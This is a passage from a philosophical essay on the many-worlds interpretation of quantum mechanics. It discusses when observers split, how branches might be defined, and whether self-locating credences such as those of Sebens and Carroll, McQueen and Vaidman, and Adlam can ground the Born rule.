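Local branching handles Kent's questions about reference frames better than global branching does, since an observer's state changes at a definite point in her life. But it removes most of the uncertainty that Sebens and Carroll want, because an observer who splits only when the effects reach her will usually split as she learns the result, except in unusual cases such as the sleeping pill case.

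Saunders and Wilson avoid the problem of timing because, on their view, nobody splits. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) explains that the worlds that diverge at the measurement were distinct all along, each with its own observer. Alice can therefore be uncertain which world is hers without any distant event affecting her. Kent also mentions this possibility, describing each copy of an observer as destined from birth to see certain results. Wilson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics Without Branching Time*, holds that the formalism permits both branching and parallel worlds. Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, agrees that the mathematics leaves the choice open, and argues that we should choose the reading that helps us understand the theory.

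Lu objects that if only the wave function exists, there is no deep difference between one world and several that are exactly alike. A difference substantial enough to give Alice something to be ignorant of would have to be added to the theory.

Vaidman makes a related argument against a version, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, in which the worlds overlap. In this version, a person is a whole history extended through time, and two people can share their early lives as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. The Alice who will see "up" and the Alice who will see "down" are then both present before the measurement. Vaidman replies that a driver on the shared stretch can wonder which road she will take because she will take only one, whereas Alice goes both ways, like a photon at a beam splitter. Before the measurement, Alice is only the wave function of her particles, and nothing in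 it distinguishes one history from the other. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, still thinks that self-location in worlds extended through time can make sense of probability, but combines this with a time-symmetric reformulation of quantum theory.

Alice can be uncertain only if there is a fact she does not know. Saunders may be right that we are free to choose the more helpful description, but its helpfulness does not create such a fact.

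### Partial splits and branches that rejoin

Kent also asks what happens to an observer when decoherence is incomplete. Suppose each environmental particle that meets the apparatus ends up in one of two states, depending on the result, and these states have an overlap of 0.9. The overlap for the whole environment is the product of the individual overlaps, so it is 0.35 after 10 particles, about 0.00003 after 100, and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000. Interference fades quickly but smoothly, so no single particle turns one branch into two. A dividing cell also doesn't become two cells at an exact instant, yet there is clearly one cell before and two after. If observers do split, the lack of an exact moment seems to be no more of a problem for them than it is for cells.

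Branches that rejoin are harder to accommodate. The Schrödinger equation is reversible, so Bob could in principle measure a particle and later undo the measurement. *Restoring Locality* points out that when he then meets Alice, neither of them will know what the result was. If branching is global, there were two Alices for a while, one in each of Bob's branches. They then merged without noticing anything, and nothing remains to determine which of them she had been. If branching is local, she never split, which seems much more sensible.

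In practice, nobody could undo a measurement that has left traces throughout a laboratory. But Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, notes that a finite region with finite energy has room for only a finite number of fully distinct branches, and that nobody knows exactly when they stop forming or begin to recombine. This limit is too remote to affect anyone waiting for the result of an experiment, but it suggests that the branching tree is a long-lasting approximation rather than an exact feature of the world.

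### The detector's reading on my branch

Sebens and Carroll hoped to avoid counting branches by stating their principle in terms of the reduced density matrix of the observer and detector. In their two-particle example, this matrix has an entry of one half for "up" and another for "down", and it doesn't change when the second measurement turns two branches into three. Kent agrees that it would be good to do without a definite number of branches, but thinks the restatement doesn't solve the main problem. The probability of one half is still the probability that the detector registered "up" on *my* branch, so all the earlier questions still apply.

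The matrix does not help answer them, because Alice is in the same ready state in both entries. If we average out the detector as well, the matrix for Alice alone has a single entry, for the ready state, with weight one, so nothing in it corresponds to two positions she might occupy.

### Adding minds, or a rule for branches

Albert and Loewer's many-minds theory would supply the missing fact by giving each observer infinitely many minds in addition to the wave function. When her brain enters a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down", each mind goes at random to one of the two experiences, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Every mind therefore has a single, definite history, and Vaidman accepts that in such a theory people could be histories extended through time. For Sebens and Carroll's purposes, the minds would have to separate as soon as the apparatus registered the result,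 while the observer's brain was still in the same state on both branches. Adding non-physical minds and a random law for them sacrifices much of the simplicity that attracts people to many worlds.

Kent's other suggestion is a rule that takes the initial state of the universe and its law of evolution and yields an objective set of branches. He has in mind work by Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2013), in *The Objective past of a quantum universe*, who describe the universe in terms of histories, or sequences of events at different times. A set of histories is consistent when their probabilities add up in the ordinary way, but almost all consistent sets look nothing like the world we see. Riedel and colleagues therefore also require many separate parts of the environment to carry a record of the same history. In the simplest case, with two alternatives s₁ and s₂, the state has the form

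c₁|s₁⟩|F₁⟩|F₁′⟩|F₁″⟩… + c₂|s₂⟩|F₂⟩|F₂′⟩|F₂″⟩…

Each F is the state of one part of the environment, such as a batch of scattered light, from which someone could find out which alternative occurred. This excludes most of the unwanted sets. But the method assumes the Born rule and a universe already divided into parts. Kent calls it intriguing but tentative. He adds that it is non-relativistic, so it can't help with the questions about reference frames.

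Later work has made progress but hasn't settled the matter. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg, 2026) extends the approach to records of things that no longer exist, such as dinosaur fossils. It shows that multiple records of past events guarantee consistent histories, but it still assumes a given division into parts. Riedel wants a procedure that could find the branches from the wave function alone, without anyone first specifying which variables matter. Under fairly mild assumptions, records can pick out a unique set of components. But this requires choosing a length scale, and the components probably don't form a tree in which each branch descends from a single earlier one.

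Riedel discusses two newer proposals based on complexity, which is roughly the number of simple, local operations needed to turn one quantum state into another. Don Weingarten chooses the division into components that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ(Cᵢ² − b ln wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of component i, Cᵢ is its complexity relative to empty space, and b is a constant. The first term favours simple components, and the second discourages dividing the wave function into too many of them. For any given b, the rule yields one exact set of branches, and Weingarten has shown how it might be made compatible with relativity. But the theory does not fix b, and Riedel worries that a sharp threshold fits badly with decoherence, which is gradual. Jordan Taylor and Ian McCulloch instead count components as branches if simple operations can tell them apart but only very complex ones could make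 them interfere. Their definition has a clearer physical motivation, but it allows several incompatible sets of branches for the same wave function and has no relativistic version yet.

*Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system* (Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues, 2026) explicitly constructs branches in a model of many spins with no outside environment. The collective spin represents the visible, large-scale world, and the detailed arrangement of the individual spins records its history. In simulations with 100 spins, these records overlapped less and less as the histories moved apart, so the histories stopped interfering. This is a detailed example of branching, but the physicists chose the collective spin as the visible variable in advance. A general rule for defining branches would have to specify how to select that variable.

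Sebens and Carroll would need more than a perfect rule for determining which branches exist, because such a rule would not settle whether an observer in the same state on two branches is one person or two.

### Why not keep just one branch?

Kent thinks that a good rule for defining branches would make many worlds unnecessary. If natural postulates that respect the symmetries of physics defined an objective set of branches, it would be simpler to suppose that only one branch is real, selected at random with probabilities given by the branch weights. An observer waiting for a result would then be uncertain in the ordinary way about what had happened.

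Vaidman prefers many worlds because the alternatives bring back randomness and action at a distance. The physicist John Bell's definition of local causality, which Norsen quotes, requires that once we have fully specified the events that could have influenced a result, learning about distant events should not change its probability. If Alice and Bob measure entangled particles and only one branch occurs, at random, Bob's chance of seeing "down" is one half given everything in his past, but "down" becomes certain once we also know that Alice, far away, has seen "up", so the one-branch theory violates local causality.

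Kent could reply that the random choice is of a whole history, not of one result after another, so nothing has to travel from Alice to Bob and no reference frame is special. He has proposed a one-world version of quantum theory that aims to respect relativity. This would not satisfy Bell's definition, but it makes "action at a distance" a less obvious description of what goes wrong. The complaint about randomness is fair, but many-worlds theory avoids randomness only by adding a postulate about the probabilities of self-location. Vaidman accepts that we need this postulate and that the deterministic law for the wave function does not fully describe nature. Kent's alternative treats the same weights as the chances of a random choice, and he does not have to explain how an observer who has not changed could be uncertain which copy she is.

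## If there are several copies, what fixes the credence of being each one?

An observer who has split, like the sleepers in rooms A and B, still needs a reason to assign a particular credence to being in room A. The same problem arises in anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe when several observers share one's evidence. Kent questions whether the copies exist, not how to divide credence among them, and his paper does not discuss anthropic principles. But Sebens and Carroll rely on the comparison with anthropic reasoning because they want one principle to cover both quantum branches and ordinary duplicates.

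The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a rule for duplicates in 2004. Suppose that a universe U contains N copies of a person, all with the same experiences and apparent memories, and that a hypothesis H is true of N(H) of them. By Elga's principle, known as Indifference, each copy should have the credence

P(H|U) = N(H)/N

In Elga's example, Dr Evil is on his lunar battle station when he receives a message that philosophers on Earth have built a replica of the station with a perfect duplicate of him inside. The duplicate, Dup, has just received the same message. One of the two is on the moon, so each should give a credence of one half to being there.

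Elga argues for the principle by adding a coin toss. While a man called Al and his duplicate sleep, someone tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version only one of them wakes, and he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga thinks he should still give heads a credence of 10%, and that if both wake, each should give heads the same credence conditional on that either-or statement. If a is the credence in being Al and d the credence in being the duplicate, then 0.1a/(0.1a + 0.9d) = 0.1, which is true only if a = d. The calculation assumes that the toss has no bearing on which of them one is. Sebens and Carroll point out that this is very close to their own principle, ESP, that the environment should not affect such credences.

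Dr Evil and Dup are clearly two people, with separate bodies in separate places. Before Alice looks at her result, she may have just one body in one state, and Kent's objection depends on this difference. Vaidman also compares self-location in many-worlds theory to Dr Evil's situation, but only for observers who have split.

### Counting branches

If Alice does have a copy on every branch, Indifference threatens many-worlds theory. Sebens and Carroll show this with an example they call Once-or-Twice, in which a second spin measurement takes place only if the first gives "up". Alice has not looked at the results. After the first measurement there are two branches, and Indifference and the Born rule both give "down" a probability of one half. After the second there are three branches, and the first result was "down" on only one of them. Indifference now gives that result a probability of one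 third, but the Born rule still gives it one half.

Experiments support the Born rule, so if Indifference applied to branches, many-worlds theory would make false predictions in most experiments and we would have to reject it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected it for this kind of reason. Many-worlds theorists can reply that real branches have no definite number, so they cannot be counted. Sebens and Carroll grant that this weakens the objection, but they still want to know what is wrong with Indifference in idealised cases where the number is definite.

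Sebens and Carroll object that in Once-or-Twice, a measurement elsewhere lowers Alice's credence that her own detector shows "down" from one half to one third, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device. Wallace objects to such changes in general, because he thinks a rational person's attitudes should remain consistent over time. Sebens and Carroll disagree. If Dr Evil knew about the philosophers' plan in advance, his credence in being on the moon would fall as soon as the philosophers made the duplicate, and Sebens and Carroll see nothing irrational in that.

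### One principle for duplicates and branches

By itself, ESP lets Dr Evil divide his credence however he likes, as long as the division does not depend on irrelevant matters such as the weather on Neptune. To recover Indifference, Sebens and Carroll add that it should not matter where or when each copy exists. If the lunar station were moved to Earth and the replica to the moon, Dr Evil's credence in being in a given station should stay the same. But the stations are identical, so the exchange leaves the universe unchanged, and the two credences must therefore be equal. This argument fails for two branches of unequal weight, because the weights are part of the quantum state and swapping them produces a different state.

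Sebens and Carroll, however, restrict ESP to changes that create no further copies. If the philosophers built a third station on Neptune, Dr Evil would have to take it into account, because otherwise he would keep giving one half to each of the first two stations and have nothing left for the third. Yet Sebens and Carroll treat the second measurement in Once-or-Twice as irrelevant, even though on their view it creates another Alice. They reply that the new Alice does not end up with a credence of zero, since the two copies on the "up" side can share the half that belonged to one. They concede that this does not completely vindicate the principle.

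Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, argue that the quantum version of ESP is not a special case of the plausible general principle. They think only the success of quantum mechanics, including its use of the Born rule, can support the quantum version, so that version cannot be used to derive the rule. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics* (2016) also says the argument for ESP appears circular and suggests treating ESP as an unproven assumption. Tappenden says a critic could accuse Sebens and Carroll of designing a principle to get the answer they wanted, and thinks they need a deeper reason to reject Indifference.

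The example of the station on Neptune supports these critics. We readily agree that distant events are irrelevant when they don't change the number of copies, but not when they do. We can treat a new branch as irrelevant and a new body as relevant only if we already think that credence follows weight in the first case and number in the second. If branching is local, the second measurement creates no new Alice, so we can easily accept that it is irrelevant. But then the first measurement hasn't created a second Alice either, so she has no credences about which copy she is for the second measurement to change.

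### Sleeping Beauty and very large universes

ESP also fixes credences when an observer is unsure of both her branch and her place within it. Sebens and Carroll illustrate this with two quantum versions of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and measure a sideways spin. If the result is "down", they wake her on Monday. If it is "up", they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she remembers nothing after Sunday and wonders how likely "up" is.

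In the other version, the researchers wake her only once on each branch. If the first result is "up", they measure a second sideways spin and wake her on Monday if it is "up" or on Tuesday if it is "down". If the first result is "down", they wake her on Monday.

To calculate her credences, give each awakening the weight of its branch and divide by the total for all the awakenings she cannot tell apart:

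| Awakening | Weight with two branches | Weight with three branches |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first result "up" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, first result "up" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Monday, first result "down" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/2 | 1 |
| Credence in "up" | 2/3 | 1/2 |

With two branches, the "up" branch contains two awakenings, and each gets the branch's full weight of one half. With three branches, those two awakenings are on separate branches, which share that weight.

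These answers depend partly on the copies that Kent disputes. Beauty wakes twice on the "up" branch of the first version, so comparing Monday with Tuesday there requires no extra copies. But on Monday she wakes in the same bed and the same state whether the result was "up" or "down". By McQueen and Vaidman's standard, she is one person on both branches and cannot ask which branch she is on. The researchers could make the question meaningful by moving her to a different room for each result. They would then need another argument for the weights, because Sebens and Carroll's proof requires an observer whose state is the same on every branch.

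The general rule for observers Oᵢ with matching experiences, on branches of weight wᵢ, is

P(Oᵢ|U) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

This reduces to Indifference when the observers are all on one branch, and to the Born rule when each branch contains exactly one.

Sebens and Carroll use it on a problem that the physicist Don Page raised about very large universes. Suppose that many identical observers are each about to measure a spin, and that their particles are in different states. The Born rule gives the probability of "up" for each particle, but an observer does not know which particle is hers. Page showed that no projection operator, the mathematical object that normally represents a measurement result, gives the probability she needs. Sebens and Carroll first divide her credence among the observers and then apply the Born rule to each particle:

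P(up|U) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ|U) |aᵢ|²

Here aᵢ is the amplitude for "up" of observer i's particle. If two observers are on the same branch, and their probabilities of "up" are 90% and 30%, the rule gives 60%. The rule can fail in an infinite universe. If the number of observers on a branch grows as e^(ωt) while its amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt), their total weight is finite only if 2γ is greater than ω. Otherwise the sums diverge and the rule gives no answer.

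Distant observers on one branch are separate people, so dividing credence among them does not depend on the copies Kent disputes. Sebens and Carroll's interpretation of the factor |aᵢ|² does depend on those copies, because they treat it as the credence of someone who has not yet looked at a result that already exists. Kent could keep the formula by supposing that only one branch is real and treating |aᵢ|² as an ordinary chance.

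### A derivation for observers who have split

McQueen and Vaidman derive the Born rule from a case in which the observers end up in different places. A particle is spread over three distant points on a circle, A, B and C, with an amplitude of 1/√3 at each. Alex is asleep at A, Bob at B and Charlie at C, each in a room marked "ready". If the detector at a man's point finds the particle, he wakes in an identical room nearby, marked "found". Alex therefore has successors in two rooms, and each can ask which room he is in.

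In every world exactly one of the three men is in a "found" room. McQueen and Vaidman infer that the probabilities of the three possibilities add up to one. Since the situation is symmetrical, each is one third.

McQueen and Vaidman then break the symmetry. The parts of the particle's wave at B and C meet at a beam splitter and travel together to a fourth place, D, where Daniel is asleep in the same arrangement. Only two worlds result, one in which Alex is in his "found" room and one in which Daniel is in his. The reduced density matrix at A is the same as before, one third "found" and two thirds "ready". They assume that whatever happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate vicinity. So Alex's credence in "found" is still one third, and Daniel's world has the other two thirds, whereas counting worlds would give each one half. The same method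 works for other fractions. If the amplitude at A is √(M/N) and each of N − M other places has an amplitude of 1/√N, each of those places has probability 1/N, which leaves M/N for A. They cover the remaining cases by appealing to continuity.

Locality plays much the same role here as the Epistemic Separability Principle (ESP) did for Sebens and Carroll, so we can ask whether a rational credence is something that "happens" in a region. McQueen and Vaidman answer that Alex can test his credence within the region by repeating the experiment and recording how often he ends up in "found". However, some of his successors will record frequencies very different from that credence. McQueen and Vaidman reply that tests of a collapse theory can also go wrong by bad luck. But a collapse theory already includes the chances that make such luck unlikely, and the derivation was supposed to provide their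 equivalent for many worlds.

The symmetrical case has a gap too. Alex's state in the "ready" room is the same whether the particle was at B or at C, so by McQueen and Vaidman's own standard he is one person in two worlds, and he has two successors, not three. Symmetry requires Alex, Bob and Charlie to have the same credence in "found", but it could be one half for each of them, because the credences of three different people need not add up to one. We could close the gap by sending Alex to one of three rooms, depending on where the particle was. That fix also requires an assumption that Vaidman makes explicit in his 2025 paper: when an agent splits into several nearby agents, the probabilities of being each of them add up to the probability of being in that place before the split.

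Vaidman splits agents in this way until they all have equal amplitudes, makes their local states identical and arranges them symmetrically. He applies Indifference only after these steps. Before that, he thinks the unequal amplitudes are a reason to treat the agents differently, even though the agents feel the same from the inside. He and McQueen compare giving equal credence to worlds with unequal amplitudes to dropping someone blindfolded at a random point in America and asking her to consider every U.S. state equally likely.

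Gao thinks only an unsplit Alex could have the mixed matrix at A, and adds that this matrix would give wrong predictions after an observation. An observer who has seen "up" is certain to see "up" again if she repeats the measurement, but a half-and-half matrix would give her only an even chance. Neither point seems decisive. The matrix can describe the region, with a successor in each room, without being the state of either successor. Each successor can use it until he opens his eyes, then keep only the part that matches what he sees, as people do with any evidence.

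In 2025 Vaidman writes that any proof of the Born rule needs an additional assumption, and that the Schrödinger equation is equally consistent with a law that gives every world the same probability. Experiments rule that law out. He says that all interpretations of quantum mechanics have the Born rule as an extra postulate, but that many-worlds theory is worse off because even defining such a postulate is hard there. The postulate concerns what an observer should expect and does not correspond to any objective feature of the quantum state. Vaidman values the derivations because they make the postulate plausible. This claim is much more modest than Sebens and Carroll's and better matches what the arguments achieve.

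### A doubt about undisputed copies

If someone gave Kent the account of branches and observers he asks for, and it implied that there are two observers before either looks, his objection would be answered. But there might still be no correct credence for the observers to have. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that only consistency constrains a person's credences about which copy they are, if all the copies belong to the same possible world. The argument applies to Dr Evil and Dup as much as to copies on different branches.

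In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines seven duplicates who wake with their hair dyed in the seven colours of the rainbow, after the original person has been destroyed. No process puts anyone in one duplicate rather than another, so there is no objective chance of being the red-haired one for a credence to match. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only a superficial kind, because she is really wondering how long she slept, which a biological process has settled.

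According to Adlam, betting does not supply the missing constraint. Adlam adapts an idea of Albert's and imagines five copies with the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, who spend a year in a coma on rations proportional to their numbers. On waking, each bets on her own number. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If they care about copies in proportion to body mass, they should bet on 10, as long as the best-fed copy outweighs the two with a 1 combined. In general, if cᵢ is how much they care about copy i, they should bet as if the probability of being that copy were cᵢ/Σⱼcⱼ. This has the same form as Sebens and Carroll's rule, with concern in place of branch weight. Adlam argues that these credences are not rationally required, because rationality does not dictate whom we should care about.

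Adlam thinks aiming at the truth doesn't help either. Indifference requires us to decide which possibilities to treat equally. We can divide the results of rolling a die into six faces, or into "one" and "not one", and we choose between these by considering how people throw dice. No similar process decides which copy I am. Adlam therefore rejects the symmetry arguments of Sebens and Carroll and of McQueen and Vaidman, because their symmetries belong to the process that produces all the copies. Adlam also rejects Elga's argument from the coin toss. When only one man wakes, the coin settles who he is, and Adlam sees no reason to carry the resulting credence over to the case where both wake.

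This is hard to accept completely. If all seven duplicates had red hair, each could be certain that hers was red. If six had red hair and one had blue, Adlam would allow each to be almost certain that hers was blue. Adlam considers a similar argument about simulated people and replies that certainty in the first case implies nothing about the second. That reply is consistent, but six of the seven would be badly wrong, and Adlam has to say that this is a failure only if the goal is for most of the copies to be right.

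Suppose two versions of many-worlds theory assign different weights to an outcome, and an observer sees that outcome. Sebens and Carroll think she should become more confident in the version that gave it more weight. On Adlam's view, neither version determines how strongly she should expect the outcome, so seeing it does not favour either. If Adlam is right, measurement results under many-worlds theory would not support quantum theory in the way that physicists suppose.

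Albert makes a related complaint in a lecture that Vaidman quotes. He argues that if probabilities are about self-location, a scientist can say only that a theory is well confirmed "for me", and true or false of the world centred on herself. He finds this outrageous because it gives up much of the objectivity that science has traditionally aimed for, and he thinks there are other solutions to the measurement problem that do not require giving that up.

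Vaidman agrees that the probability is subjective and that no outsider could confirm it, even with technology that could manipulate superpositions of people. He also agrees that accepting a law about what conscious beings should expect is a radical change for science. But he sees no difference in the evidence, because an observer on any branch has exactly the experiences she would have had if the wave function had collapsed to that branch.

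The experiences are the same, but how far they support a theory depends on how probable the theory makes them. A collapse theory gives each outcome a chance of occurring, whoever sees it. In many-worlds theory every outcome is certain to occur, and weights become probabilities only through Vaidman's postulate. If we accept the postulate as part of the theory, an observer can test the theory and postulate together in the usual way, and a long run of low-weight results would give her reason to doubt them. Adlam would deny that such a postulate can be a law, because nothing in the world selects which copy the observer is.
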